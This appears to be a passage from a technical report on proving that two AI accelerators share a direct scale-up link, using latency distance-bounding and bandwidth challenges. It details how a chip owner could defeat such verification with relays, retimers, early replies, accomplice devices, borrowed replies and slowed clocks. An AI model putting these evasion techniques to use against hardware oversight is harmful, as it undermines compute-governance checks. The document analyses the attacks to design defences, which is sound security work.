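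| Route | Typical round trip | Slowest 1% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink through a switch, GB200 GPUs | 2.2 µs | Not given |
| InfiniBand, H200 GPUs, fastest software | 5.9 µs | Over 8.9 µs |
| InfiniBand, H200 GPUs, slowest software | 21.5 µs | Not given |
| InfiniBand, GB200 GPUs, fastest to slowest software | 7.5 to 25 µs | Not given |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet, programmable chip to CPU and back | 2.7 µs | Over 3.0 µs |
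| 10-gigabit Ethernet, programmable chip to GPU and back | 6.4 µs | Over 245 µs |

GPUs connected by NVLink without a switch, such as those on the four-GPU H100 boards in *Move the Query, Not the Cache* (2026), should reply slightly faster than those in the first row because the message skips one device. PCIe can be faster still. A doctoral thesis by Puddu cites latencies as low as 1 µs for programmable chips that plug into a PCIe slot.

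On these typical figures, a threshold of 4 µs would separate NVLink from ordinary InfiniBand between GPUs. The fastest InfiniBand result came from a CPU core that Baydamirli and colleagues dedicated to the task. When they first warmed up the core with sustained work, 99% of replies arrived within 5.6 µs instead of 8.9 µs, so an owner could bring typical replies somewhat closer to the threshold. The verifier would also want to know how often NVLink replies take longer than 4 µs, which the single figure from Shen and colleagues does not show.

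The same 4 µs threshold would not separate NVLink from Ethernet with specialised hardware at one end. The Ethernet round trip takes 2.7 µs, only half a microsecond longer than NVLink's, although 10-gigabit Ethernet carries about a seven-hundredth of the 900 gigabytes per second in each direction that *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) lists for NVLink on a Blackwell GPU. The Ethernet test did not involve two GPUs, so the two times are not directly comparable, but an owner who builds a relay can also use specialised hardware. A direct NVLink round trip takes 2.2 µs, which leaves 1.8 µs for such a relay. If the relay itself adds no delay, that is enough for 180 metres of fibre each way, so chip B could be in another hall.

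Timing at this level also cannot show how many switches a message passes through. *Move the Query, Not the Cache* compares two H100 servers on the same InfiniBand switch with two that communicate across the central layer of the network. The round-trip times were identical, because a few extra switches add too little delay to notice next to the time taken by the software and network cards.

### Why replies vary so much

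Some of the delay comes from serialisation, the time needed to put a message onto the wire. At 10 gigabits per second, a 128-byte message takes about 100 ns, as long as a signal takes to travel 10 metres of cable and back. On a fast InfiniBand link, at 50 gigabytes per second, it takes under 3 ns. This delay is the same every time unless the message has to wait behind another. A single 4,096-byte packet ahead of it adds about 80 ns on the InfiniBand link, and long queues add much more. When Baydamirli and colleagues sent background traffic through the same queue as their timed messages, one widely used library became 670 times slower once a single group of GPU threads had started sending. With more traffic, some round trips took tens of milliseconds.

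Error correction adds another delay. The sender attaches check symbols to each block of data, and the receiver normally waits for the whole block before passing any of it on. A common Ethernet code uses blocks of 5,440 bits, which take about 50 ns to arrive on a 100-gigabit lane. A verifier could subtract this constant delay, but it could not predict when a block will arrive too damaged to repair and the hardware will have to resend it.

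Software causes the largest differences in travel time. In the measurements by Baydamirli and colleagues, the slowest library took more than three times as long as the fastest code over the same cards and cables. One reason is that a GPU must make sure its data is visible to the network card before telling the card to send it. The time to issue a message varied by a factor of 3.7 depending on which safe method the GPU used to do this. A GPU that lowers its clock speed to save power also communicates more slowly. The layout of the machine can matter more than the speed of the link. The GB200 systems had InfiniBand links twice as fast as those of the H200 systems, but their round trips were longer because the network card has to reach the GPU's memory through the CPU.

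The verifier can reduce this noise by repeating the test and looking at the fastest replies. Queues, software and relays only add delay, so the fastest of many honest replies comes close to the hardware's true minimum. This helps only if that minimum is short and well known. If the fastest reply takes 2.2 µs and the manufacturer can vouch for that figure only to within 10%, the uncertainty is enough to hide 22 metres of cable each way.

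### ProximiTEE and simTPM

Two research groups have built timing tests for a similar problem, in which one device must show that it is in the same machine as another.

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) aims to protect Intel SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program, called an enclave, from the rest of its computer. An enclave can attest itself to a remote user, but malicious software on the computer can redirect the user's request to an enclave on a different machine. *ProximiTEE* adds a small trusted device that plugs into the computer's USB port. The remote user opens a secure connection to this device, which then checks the enclave's attestation and sets up an encrypted channel to it. In each timed round, the device sends a random number r, and the enclave must return r + 1.

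Puddu's thesis reports measurements from 20 million rounds. Replies from a local enclave took 185 µs on average, and 95% took between 150 and 200 µs. To simulate a relay, the researchers connected a second computer by a 1-metre Ethernet cable. They let it answer from precomputed responses and halved its network delays to allow for better equipment. Relayed replies still took 264 µs on average. The device accepts an enclave if at least 15 of 50 replies arrive within 186 µs. On the measured distributions, a genuine enclave fails about once in 40 million attempts, and the relay succeeds with probability 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴.

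That last figure applies only to the relay they simulated. Puddu acknowledges that the prototype cannot stop every relay to a neighbouring server over InfiniBand, which can have a latency as low as 7 µs. The enclave alone needs 6 to 10 µs to compute a reply, and the USB connection varies by another 10 to 20 µs, so a delay of 7 µs is easy to miss. ProximiTEE was meant for a different threat, an attacker who redirects the request over the internet to another site, and a gap of tens of microseconds is plenty to detect that. It also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the computer with the USB device, whereas the owner of a rack of accelerators has physical access to all of it.

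In *simTPM*, Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel (2019) put a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip that records which software a device has started) on a phone's SIM card. Because a thief could move the card to another phone, the card has to check that the startup code reporting to it is local. It sends a 64-bit random number, which the startup code signs and returns. In 30 trials, the reply took between 563 and 894 µs. Chakraborty and colleagues considered a threshold of 721 µs, which 83% of genuine replies would meet.

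The fastest genuine reply arrives 158 µs before that threshold. A signal can cover about 32 kilometres of fibre in that time, so the startup code could be running in a phone 16 kilometres away. Their rule for repeated tests also makes a relay attack easier, since it requires only 14 timely replies out of 30. In their data, 52% of genuine replies arrive within 649 µs. If a relay from 7 kilometres away added 72 µs to every reply, those 52% would still meet the threshold, and the relay would pass the whole test about three times in four. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that attacks on this version of the protocol are feasible.

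Computing the signature accounts for nearly all of the delay in simTPM. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020) argue in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* that the time a security module takes to sign varies too much for distance-bounding protocols, which can tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. They add that distance bounding would need special hardware with a secure connection to the security module, which ordinary devices lack, and that proximity does not identify a device if several are in range.

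The Brands–Chaum and Hancke–Kuhn protocols avoid the problem with signatures because they don't time one. Both do the slow computation in advance, so each timed round needs only a single selection or XOR. They also verify identity, because only a chip with the right key can give the right replies. The argument about hardware still applies and is the main obstacle for accelerators.

### A responder inside the port

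Ranganathan and colleagues compare the reply times of earlier distance-bounding hardware, all of it for radio. An ultra-wideband system that calculates an XOR for each bit takes about 100 ns, another design takes 40 ns, and a partly analogue circuit takes 3 ns. The fastest takes only 1 ns because it reflects the challenge back on a different radio channel without reading it, but this also means it cannot run protocols such as Brands–Chaum or Hancke–Kuhn.

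How fast the circuit has to be depends on whether B can be trusted. If B is a genuine chip that the owner cannot alter, a delay of 100 ns is as good as one of 1 ns, provided that it never changes, because A can subtract it. If the delay varies, a relay can hide its own added delay within that variation. If the owner has copied B's key and can build a faster substitute, the owner can exploit the whole processing time, and each nanosecond saved makes the substitute look 15 centimetres closer by radio. The 40 ns design therefore limits the distance to about 1 metre for a trusted device but 11 metres for an untrusted one.

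An accelerator's port would need such a circuit below the packet layer. NVLink sends data in packets, and *NVBleed* (2025) found that the smallest transfer in NVLink's first two generations is 32 bytes. A one-bit challenge would therefore take up at least 256 bits, and it would pass through the queues and error correction that make reply times vary. A better design would carry out the Hancke–Kuhn setup over the normal encrypted link and load the two lists of bits into a small memory beside the port's transceiver. The port would then briefly take one lane of the link out of normal use. When a challenge arrived on that lane, a fixed circuit would select the matching bit and send it back a set number of clock cycles later, without involving the GPU's cores, firmware or packet logic.

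As a rough example, suppose that each pass through a transceiver takes 10 ns, the selection circuit takes 20 ns and the cable is 2 metres long. A round trip includes four transceiver passes (40 ns), the selection circuit (20 ns) and 4 metres of cable (20 ns), for a total of 80 ns. If the delay in the electronics varies by 2 ns, the distance is uncertain by only 20 centimetres. The fastest Ethernet round trip in the table takes more than 30 times as long, so the owner could no longer send the timed bits through network cards, however good the software. A relay would have to handle the raw signal, add only a few nanoseconds and leave B within a metre or so of where the owner claims it is.

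Because the exchange works below error correction, some bits will arrive wrong. A could tolerate a few bad replies and add rounds to compensate, or start again after a failure. Starting again adds little risk, because each new run of 64 Hancke–Kuhn rounds gives a guessing relay only another one-in-100-million chance of passing. A port that keeps failing should still raise suspicion, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

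In a 72-GPU rack, the timed bits could not go from one GPU to the other, because the NVLink switch between them forwards packets, not raw signals. The switch would need its own responder. A and B would each time their own link to the switch, and the verifier would have to confirm that both links end at the same genuine switch. The alternative is to time small packets sent from GPU to GPU through the switch. This needs less new hardware but brings back the timing variation that the port circuit was supposed to remove.

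### From two timings to a signed record

The outside verifier is too far away to time the link itself, so it has to rely on the chips' timers and signatures. For two GPUs with a direct connection, the exchange could work as follows:

1. The verifier sends both chips a fresh random number.
2. The chips include it in the calculation that produces the two lists of reply bits, so that neither list can exist before the verifier has sent its number.
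3. A times B's replies, and then B times A's.
4. Each chip compiles a record of the verifier's number, both chips' identities, the ports and firmware in use, the number of wrong replies and all the round-trip times.
5. Each chip signs its record with its attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signatures, confirms that the two records describe the same session and compares the times with the manufacturer's reference values for that model.

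The milliseconds that messages spend on the internet do not affect the result, because only the exchange between A and B is timed. The two sets of times should also agree closely, since they cover the same cables. A mismatch would suggest a faulty timer or interference, although the owner may control the clocks that both timers use.

ProximiTEE and simTPM both send less information than this. The USB device in ProximiTEE tells the remote user only that the test succeeded. In simTPM, the SIM card updates one of its protected registers only if the signed reply arrives on time, so later attestations of that register reflect the result of the timing test but don't include the times. This keeps the report short but builds the threshold into the device. If the chips report the times themselves, the verifier can choose its own threshold, tighten it when better relays appear, and look for gradual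 changes. A record of 155 rounds in each direction would take less than a kilobyte.

Because a rack's wiring can change, the chips would need to repeat the test. ProximiTEE repeats its test 83 times a second while a connection lasts and cuts the connection if two recent replies take 205 µs or more. Accelerators could run a similar routine with little overhead. At 80 ns per round, 155 rounds in each direction would occupy one lane for about 25 µs, so a check every second would use 0.0025% of that lane's time.

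## How can a timing proof be cheated?

*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) points out that distance-bounding protocols detect unexpected delays rather than relays themselves. An owner can therefore cheat by using a relay that adds too little delay to notice, by sending replies before the challenges arrive, or by tampering with the clock that times the replies.

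Researchers distinguish four main attacks, which the table below applies to two accelerators. Chip A is genuine and times chip B's replies. Chip B is far away, but the owner claims the two are adjacent.

| Attack | What the owner does | What the owner must control | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay ("mafia fraud") | Passes messages between A and the distant B | Only the chips' surroundings | The relay's own delay |
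| Early reply ("distance fraud") | Makes B answer before the challenge reaches it | B's firmware or key | B has to guess some challenges |
| Nearby accomplice ("terrorist fraud") | Gives B's prepared answers to a device next to A | B's firmware or key | How well B's hardware guards the answers |
| Borrowed replies ("distance hijacking") | Lets a genuine chip near A complete the timed rounds, then has B sign for them | B's firmware or key | Whether each timed reply depends on B's key |

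An owner who controls both chips needs none of these attacks, because they can forge the entire record.

### A relay between two genuine chips

The relay attack works even if both chips are genuine and the owner knows none of their secrets. It is called mafia fraud because Shamir had claimed that the Fiat–Shamir protocol would stay secure even after a million uses in a Mafia-owned store.

A relay cannot return B's reply faster than a signal can travel to B and back, but the owner can gain some time by using a faster medium than the verifier expects. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) describes this attack on systems that measure distance with sound, where relaying the messages by radio makes B look far closer than it is. The paper recommends a medium in which signals travel as close as possible to the speed of light in a vacuum, and notes that this counts against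 wires and optical fibre. Signals in a cable already travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so a radio or laser relay saves only about 1.7 ns per metre each way.

The owner can also shorten B's part of the round trip. Avoine and colleagues warn that overclocking a device makes it compute its reply sooner, which leaves more time for a relay. If a packet's round trip between two GPUs takes 2.2 µs and the owner could speed up everything on that path by 10%, this would free 200 ns, enough for 20 metres of cable. With a fixed reply circuit that takes only 20 ns, the same speedup would free less than 2 ns. B's processing time should therefore be short as well as constant, even when B is genuine.

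### Relays against attestation

Relays are also a current problem for ordinary attestation, which has no timing test. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers an attacker who has a confidential-computing machine they can open and tamper with. The attacker obtains a genuine attestation report from this machine and presents it with the published certificates of a well-guarded data centre. The verifier accepts both because nothing shows that they belong to different machines. Sakurai proposes that the data centre's operator sign a certificate for each processor's unique ID, which the verifier compares with the ID in the report. This adds about 5 milliseconds to the check.

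Sakurai also discusses two attacks on attested TLS, which ties an attestation report to an encrypted internet connection. In one, the attacker redirects the connection to a different machine that runs identical software. In the other, a high-severity vulnerability listed as CVE-2026-33697, the attacker opens a session with the genuine machine and reuses its evidence in a second session with the user. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) blocks relayed evidence by using a secret key that two protected programs can both derive only if they run on the same machine.

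These defences would be hard to transfer to accelerators. Two GPUs share no processor from which to derive a secret. An inspector could sign a list of the chip IDs in a rack, but the signature would still be valid after the owner moved a board to another building. A timing test at least measures the link as it is at the time of the test. *TEE Anchor* also assumes that the attacker cannot touch the operator's machines, whereas in adjacency verification the operator is the potential attacker.

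### Spare time inside a symbol or packet

A receiver usually adds up the signal over a whole symbol, the stretch of signal that represents one or more bits, before deciding what was sent. Clulow and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this. An attacker who receives the signal m times more clearly than an ordinary receiver needs can read a symbol after 1/m of its duration. When sending, the attacker can stay silent until the last 1/m of the symbol and then transmit at m times the normal amplitude, because the receiver still gets the same total. With m = 5, each trick saves four-fifths of a symbol's duration.

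The MICA2, for example, is a wireless sensor that sends 38,400 bits per second, so each bit lasts 26 µs. A radio wave travels 7.8 kilometres in that time, but the sensor's range is only 300 metres. Much faster devices have had similar weaknesses. In *Ghost Peak*, Leu, Camurati and colleagues demonstrated a practical attack that reduces the distance measured between the Apple U1 chips used in iPhones and AirTags.

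A scale-up link leaves a cheater very little time to exploit within a symbol. On a 224-gigabit-per-second lane with two bits per symbol, a symbol lasts 9 picoseconds, in which a signal travels 2 millimetres along a cable. If a designer slowed the timed lane to 1 gigabit per second to make it more reliable, a signal would travel 20 centimetres during each bit.

Packets and error-correction blocks leave much more room for cheating. A genuine chip waits for a whole packet, including its checksum, before acting on the contents. A substitute device with B's key could act as soon as the challenge bit arrived, and could already be sending the predictable header of its reply. If an error-correction block takes 50 ns to arrive, the substitute could save up to 50 ns on the challenge and another 50 ns on the reply, which would make it appear as much as 10 metres closer than it is.

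A compromised B can also cheat by guessing the end of a long challenge. If the challenge and the reply are each a single n-bit message, B can guess the last bit of the challenge and start its reply two bit periods early, with a 50% chance of success however large n is. In n separate one-bit rounds, it would have to guess correctly every time. Each guessed bit makes B look only about a millimetre closer at the speed of a scale-up link, but can make it look kilometres closer on a slow radio link.

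Clulow and colleagues therefore recommend single-bit challenges, the shortest possible symbols and an instant reply. They also recommend tolerating some wrong bits during the timed rounds, because error correction takes too long. These measures are possible with a reply circuit inside the port, below the packet layer, but not with a test that times ordinary packets between GPUs.

### Retimers

A retimer, which normally cleans up the signal on a long cable, can also serve as a relay on a scale-up link. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) puts the delay of current retimers at about 60 ns per pass and predicts a longer delay on 224-gigabit lanes. The challenge and the reply each pass through the retimer once, so it adds about 120 ns to the round trip. Each metre of cable adds 10 ns to the round trip, so one retimer adds as much delay as about 12 metres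 of cable.

In a packet test with a round trip of 2.2 µs, an extra 120 ns is only about 5% and could be lost in the normal variation. For a reply circuit in the port, the earlier example gave a round trip of 80 ns, which a retimer would raise to 200 ns. (The 80 ns may be optimistic, because a port's electronics do much the same work as a retimer. A longer delay would do little harm if it were constant.)

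A verifier with such a precise test has to decide whether to allow retimers, since engineers have good reasons to use them on longer cables. Excluding them would fail some legitimate racks, but a threshold that allows one retimer also allows 12 metres of extra cable, because both add the same delay. One solution is to treat the retimer like an NVLink switch and give it its own key and reply circuit. Each chip would then time its own stretch of cable to the retimer.

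The verifier's own equipment could cause the same difficulty. nacicankaya suggests that inspectors could use retimers to copy traffic from copper links for later checks. Each retimer would add 60 ns, so the verifier would have to adjust the expected times.

A relay may also be faster than a commercial retimer, so the retimer's delay is not a safe lower bound. *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (Poturalski, Papadimitratos and Hubaux, 2008) cites a radio relay with a delay of 40 ns. An analogue amplifier, which strengthens a signal without decoding it, can be much faster.

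### A distant chip that answers early

If the owner controls B, B can answer before the challenge arrives. Suppose B is 100 metres of fibre away but the owner claims it is 2 metres away. Each message takes 490 ns longer than it would over 2 metres, so to hide the delay, B has to send its reply 980 ns before it receives the challenge.

B's chance of success depends on the protocol. In Brands–Chaum, the correct reply always depends on the challenge, so B has to guess and is right half the time. In Hancke–Kuhn, B knows both lists of reply bits. In about half the rounds the two lists contain the same bit, so B can answer correctly without knowing the challenge. It has to guess in the other rounds, which makes its overall chance 3/4 per round, the same as a relay's.

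B can improve those odds by preparing. *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Sohizadeh Abyaneh, 2011) distinguishes "black-box" devices, whose calculations the attacker cannot see or change, from "white-box" devices, which the attacker fully controls. One white-box attacker repeats the protocol's calculation many times in the pause before the timed rounds.

In Hancke–Kuhn, both lists depend partly on a random number that B supplies. If B sees A's random number first, it can try many numbers of its own and send the one that makes the two lists most alike. With 64 rounds and a million tries, B would typically find a pair of lists that agree in about 51 places. It would then have to guess only the other 13 replies, so its chance of passing would rise from one in 100 million to about one in 8,000.

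The protocol can prevent this search by making B commit to its random number before it sees A's. Extra rounds also help. The strongest defence is a reply circuit that B's firmware cannot control, because the circuit sends nothing until a challenge arrives. An owner could then not answer early by altering only the firmware. They would also need B's key and a substitute for its port.

### A distant chip with a nearby accomplice

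An owner who controls B can avoid guessing by putting a second device next to A. In Hancke–Kuhn, B sends this device both lists before the timed rounds begin, so the device can answer every challenge correctly and on time. In Brands–Chaum, B sends its secret bits to the device, which later sends back the challenges it received so that B can sign them. In both cases, B's long-term key never leaves the chip.

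Several protocols are designed to deter this by hiding the long-term key in the two lists. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual method. One list is a temporary key a, and the other is a ⊕ x, where x is B's long-term key. Each list looks random on its own, but an accomplice with both can combine them to get x.

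The deterrent works only if B's holder does not want to share the key. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues find in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* that every published defence of this kind relies on this assumption. It might be reasonable for a person with an access card, who would not want an accomplice to impersonate them later. But the owner of a data centre also owns the accomplice, so has no such reason to keep the key secret. Clulow and colleagues leave the attack out of their analysis because a dishonest device can always give its keys to a partner.

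Hiding the key in the replies also creates a new risk. Peris-Lopez and colleagues show that if a device ever repeats a random number, an eavesdropper can compare its replies in the two sessions and work out bits of the key, x. They designed a replacement called Hitomi, but Sohizadeh Abyaneh later broke it with an attack that has a 90% chance of recovering a 128-bit key after about 280 queries to the device.

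A better design for accelerators would keep the answers inside B. Dedicated hardware could calculate both lists and write them directly to the port's memory, where firmware could not read them. Altered firmware then could not pass the key or the lists to the accomplice, and the owner would have to extract one or the other from the silicon.

*Secure Distance Bounding Verification using Physical-Channel Properties* (Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini, 2013) proves that no protocol can stop this attack without measuring time, because the accomplice can relay everything. There is an exception when the attackers can capture only a limited amount of data. The verifier sends random data so fast that any receiver can keep only a fixed fraction, so the accomplice cannot relay all of it.

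### Borrowing a neighbour's replies

Cremers and colleagues identified a further attack that needs no accomplice. The owner controls the distant chip B, while another genuine chip, C, is close to A. In the Brands–Chaum protocol, C carries out the timed rounds with A. The owner then intercepts C's final signed message and has B sign the same list of challenges and replies. The signature is valid and the times are short, so A concludes that B is nearby.

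A 72-GPU rack has many genuine neighbours whose replies an owner could use. The attack is especially useful to an owner who has altered B's firmware but cannot extract its key, because B only has to sign a list. However, the owner has to intercept the messages sent after the timed rounds to replace C's signature. This is easy if the messages pass through driver software on the owner's computer, but much harder if they stay on the encrypted scale-up link.

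Hancke–Kuhn is less vulnerable because B's key determines the timed replies themselves, so C's replies would not match what A expects from B. But Cremers and colleagues warn that it can still fail if nearby devices run a different distance-bounding protocol whose replies B can exploit. A regulator should therefore require every chip in a rack to use the same protocol.

Cremers and colleagues also show that Brands–Chaum and similar protocols can resist the attack without extra messages or cryptographic operations. In a wired system, the verifier can also compare the signed records from all the chips in a rack, because each cable has only two ends. If A's record names B as the chip on one of its ports, but C's record shows that C answered A's challenges in the same session, at least one of the records is wrong.

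### Who controls the clock?

A chip measures time by counting clock ticks, and the clock's reference signal often comes from a separate component on the circuit board. An owner who replaces or adjusts that component can change the measured time without modifying the chip. If A's clock runs 10% slow, A measures a 1,000 ns round trip as 900 ns, which makes B seem 10 metres of cable closer than it is.

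*Time for Change* (Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun, 2023) studies a similar weakness in radio ranging. In the simplest type of ranging, A subtracts B's reply time from the round-trip time, correcting for the difference between the two chips' clocks. An attacker who manipulates that difference shortens the measured distance by an amount proportional to both the clock error and the reply time. A conference presentation of the attack, *Attacking Ultra-Wideband*, shows a reduction of 12 metres.

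Short reply times largely remove the problem of small clock errors. If B takes a millisecond to reply, a clock error of 40 parts per million amounts to 40 ns, or 6 metres in a distance measured by radio. If B takes 100 ns, the same error amounts to 4 picoseconds. A 10% slowdown is a far larger error and needs other defences.

One defence against a slowed clock is to make the timer count cycles of the link's own clock. Receivers can tolerate only small differences between their clock and the sender's, so the link would fail if chip A ran 10% slower than chip B. The owner would have to slow both chips together. Clocked circuits in the chips would then take the same number of ticks as before, and only the time spent in the cable or in an independently clocked relay would look shorter. If both chips ran 10% slower, a relay that added 120 ns would still appear to add at least 108 ns.

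The chips can also check each other. The phones in the presentation resisted the attack because they use double-sided ranging, in which each device times the other and most of the clock error cancels. Comparing A's and B's records would likewise reveal if one chip's clock was wrong, but not if both chips shared a manipulated clock.

A distant verifier can detect a lasting slowdown in a chip's clock by asking the chip for a signed tick count twice, an hour apart. A clock that runs 10% slow will have fallen six minutes behind, far more than the few milliseconds of internet delay. But the timed rounds might last only 25 µs, and the owner could try to slow the clock only during them.

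An on-chip oscillator could expose such a brief change. Simple on-chip oscillators are not very accurate, because their speed varies with voltage and temperature, both of which the owner controls. But the oscillator would only have to stay steady for a few seconds, long enough for the chip to detect a sudden change in the external clock's relative speed. The verifier's hourly check would cover long-term accuracy. To defeat both checks, the owner would have to disturb the voltage so that the oscillator slowed by the same amount and at the same moment as the external clock, while keeping the chip working.

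### Chips that are close but not connected

Even with perfect clocks and two genuine chips, timing cannot always prove a direct connection. Poturalski and colleagues proved this for wireless devices using protocols that rely only on messages and timing. No such protocol can both accept genuine neighbours at every distance up to R and always reject devices that communicate only through a relay, if the relay can process a message in less than R/v, where v is the signal speed.

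The proof compares two situations:

1. A and B are genuine neighbours at distance d, and each message takes d/v to arrive. A useful protocol must sometimes accept B here.
2. A and B are closer together, but an obstacle prevents direct communication. A relay passes on each message and holds it back until exactly d/v after it was sent.
3. A and B receive the same messages at the same times in both situations, so a protocol that accepts B in the first can also accept it in the second.

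The result also appears in a later journal article, *Formal Analysis of Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks*, for which the researchers formalised some of their proofs in the proof-checking software Isabelle.

Most of the assumptions carry over to accelerators. A missing cable takes the place of the obstacle, and this is very common, since two GPUs in neighbouring racks may be a metre apart with no scale-up link between them. A port also cannot identify which device sent a signal. The main difference is that scale-up cables are short. If the longest permitted cable is 2 metres, R/v is only 10 ns, and a retimer with a 60 ns delay is too slow for the impossibility result to apply.

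Poturalski and colleagues also prove that timing is sufficient when every relay takes at least R/v. For a 2-metre cable, this minimum delay is 10 ns, or 12 ns if the timing error can reach 2 ns. For a 50-metre optical link, R/v is 250 ns, which gives a relay far more time. By their formula, a relay with a 60 ns delay that sent signals through the air could then join chips up to 57 metres apart.

Devices that know their locations can resist relays better by comparing the distance implied by the signal's travel time with the distance between their known positions, and accepting only if the two match. Poturalski and colleagues prove that this works however fast the relay is, but only if signals travel in a straight line and the attacker has no faster medium. Cabled links fail both conditions, because cables bend and radio is faster than cable. A verifier could account for bends by using the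 cable's known length instead of the chips' positions, but a signal crosses 2 metres of air in 6.7 ns and 2 metres of cable in 10 ns. A radio relay that added less than 3.3 ns of delay could therefore still match the expected time.

A relay fast enough to pass the timing test can hide a slow connection if it carries only the test. An owner could connect two GPUs in neighbouring racks with one short cable for the timed lane and send all their other data through network cards. The replies would arrive on time, but the chips would not have the bandwidth of a scale-up link. To detect this, the verifier has to test how much data the connection can carry. A relay that carries the full traffic of a scale-up link over a short distance matters less, because the chips then have the fast connection the owner claims.

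## Can two chips prove bandwidth by moving data against a clock?

In a bandwidth challenge, one chip sends another a large amount of unpredictable data, and the second chip must prove before a deadline that it received all the data. A cable that carries only the timed bits of a latency test would fail this challenge.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for accelerators, though most of its parts exist elsewhere. *VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011), which describes a system for checking the firmware of computer peripherals, briefly sketches a test based on throughput and leaves the details for future work. The closest complete protocol is for broadband. Some wireless networks pay individuals to run access points and need evidence that each access point has a good internet connection. In *Proof of Backhaul* (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2022), several servers send signed data to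 an access point at the same time, and the access point returns a short hash to show what it received. Tests lasting 100 milliseconds measured connections of up to 1 gigabit per second to within about 8%. NVLink on a Rubin GPU carries 12,000 times that rate in each direction.

### The exchange

For two genuine chips with an encrypted link, the test could work as follows:

1. The outside verifier sends both chips a fresh random number.
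2. Chip A generates a secret key in hardware, mixes in the verifier's number, and uses a cipher to expand the result into 18 gigabytes (GB) of data.
3. A starts its timer and sends the data through its scale-up port at full speed.
4. Chip B stores the data in its memory.
5. Straight after the last byte, A sends B a second random number, which determines how B must calculate a digest (a short fingerprint) of the data.
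6. B calculates the digest, authenticates it with its own key and returns it.
7. A stops the timer and compares the digest with one calculated from its own copy of the data.
8. Both chips sign a record of the amount of data, the time taken and the ports used.

B can send its own data to A at the same time, since the link carries traffic in both directions. A can also prepare the data before the timer starts, so the speed of the cipher does not affect the result. Sheng and colleagues had to compute their signatures in advance because, on a small server, the signatures for one packet took up to 1.4 ms to compute, while the packet took only 1.2 ms to send.

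### Setting the deadline

The table uses NVIDIA's current figures for Rubin and those StorageReview lists for Blackwell Ultra. The last column assumes, for illustration, that packet headers, checksums and other overhead use a fifth of the bandwidth.

| Route | Each way | 18 GB at peak speed | 18 GB at 80% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, NVLink | 1.5 TB/s | 12 ms | 15 ms |
| Rubin, all networking | 0.225 TB/s | 80 ms | 100 ms |
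| Rubin, network card only | 0.2 TB/s | 90 ms | 113 ms |
| Blackwell Ultra, NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 20 ms | 25 ms |
| Blackwell Ultra, network card | 0.1 TB/s | 180 ms | 225 ms |

A cautious verifier would assume that an honest link loses some speed to overhead and that a cheater's link loses none. On Rubin, the transfer would then take 15 ms over the honest link and 80 ms over the cheater's. Computing the digest might add another millisecond or two, because the GPU can read its memory at 19.2 TB/s. A deadline of 20 ms would therefore give honest chips about 3 ms to spare. A cheater would need an average of 0.9 TB/s to meet it, four times what one GPU's networking can carry. Two GPUs on the same Superchip could also send the data through their shared CPU, but that would take 40 ms and miss the deadline.

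The large transfer makes the difference easy to measure. The two routes differ by 65 ms for 18 GB, but for 1 megabyte they would differ by less than 4 microseconds (µs), which ordinary software delays could hide. Slowing A's clock is also much less useful than in a timing test, because the clock would have to run at a quarter of its normal speed to make 80 ms look like 20. With a larger transfer, the verifier could use its own clock. A transfer of 180 GB would fit in a Rubin GPU's memory and take 0.15 seconds over NVLink but 0.8 seconds over the network, a gap much larger than the usual variation in internet delays.

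Hourly tests would take little time. A chip that sends and receives 18 GB needs 36 GB of free memory, an eighth of its total. Copying that much data out to the CPU's memory and back would take about 0.16 seconds. With the test itself, the interruption comes to less than 0.2 seconds, or 0.005% of an hour. Testing all 2,556 pairs in a 72-GPU rack would take 71 rounds of 36 pairs each, or about 1.4 seconds of transfers. Stopping and restarting a training run would probably take longer than the test, but even a 10-second pause would use only 0.3% of the hour. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers could accept an extra cost from hardware guarantees of 1–2% in typical scenarios and 5% where regulations require them.

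### Making the data travel in full

The test works only if B cannot get the data in any way that is easier than receiving all 18 GB during the test.

The most obvious shortcut is for the owner to obtain A's 32-byte key and send it to B over any network, so that B can regenerate the whole stream itself. Sheng and colleagues call this an information-sharing attack. Truly random data has no key to leak, but generating it would be slow. The software random number generator in *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) produces 4 kilobytes per second on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, so it would need 52 days to fill 18 GB. Dedicated hardware could be much faster, but a compromised A could ignore it and use a short key anyway. The practical solution is for genuine hardware in A to generate the key, never reveal it, and erase it after the test.

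Sheng and colleagues' protocol can tolerate some dishonest servers because it uses several. Each of n servers sends k packets, and up to f servers may be dishonest. The access point replies once it has (n − f)k packets. Up to fk of these may have come from dishonest servers by another route, so only (n − 2f)k certainly crossed the connection. The protocol therefore multiplies the measured speed by (n − 2f)/(n − f). With 10 servers, 2 of them dishonest, this factor is 6/8, or 75%. In an experiment on a 250-megabit connection, 2 dishonest servers raised the measured speed to 331 megabits per second, and the correction brought it down to 249.

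Accelerators could use the same method. Ten GPUs in a rack could each send B a tenth of the data, with separate keys. Taking 75% of NVLink's 1.5 TB/s gives 1.125 TB/s, still five times the speed of a GPU's networking. However, this would measure B's connection to the NVLink switch rather than the path from A to B.

A relay could also compress the data. If a test sent zeros or a repeating pattern, the relay could send a short description instead, and shrinking the data by a factor of seven would let the network card match NVLink's speed. Good cipher output avoids this because it looks random to anyone without the key, so it does not compress. Each test also needs new data, because B could have kept the data from the previous one.

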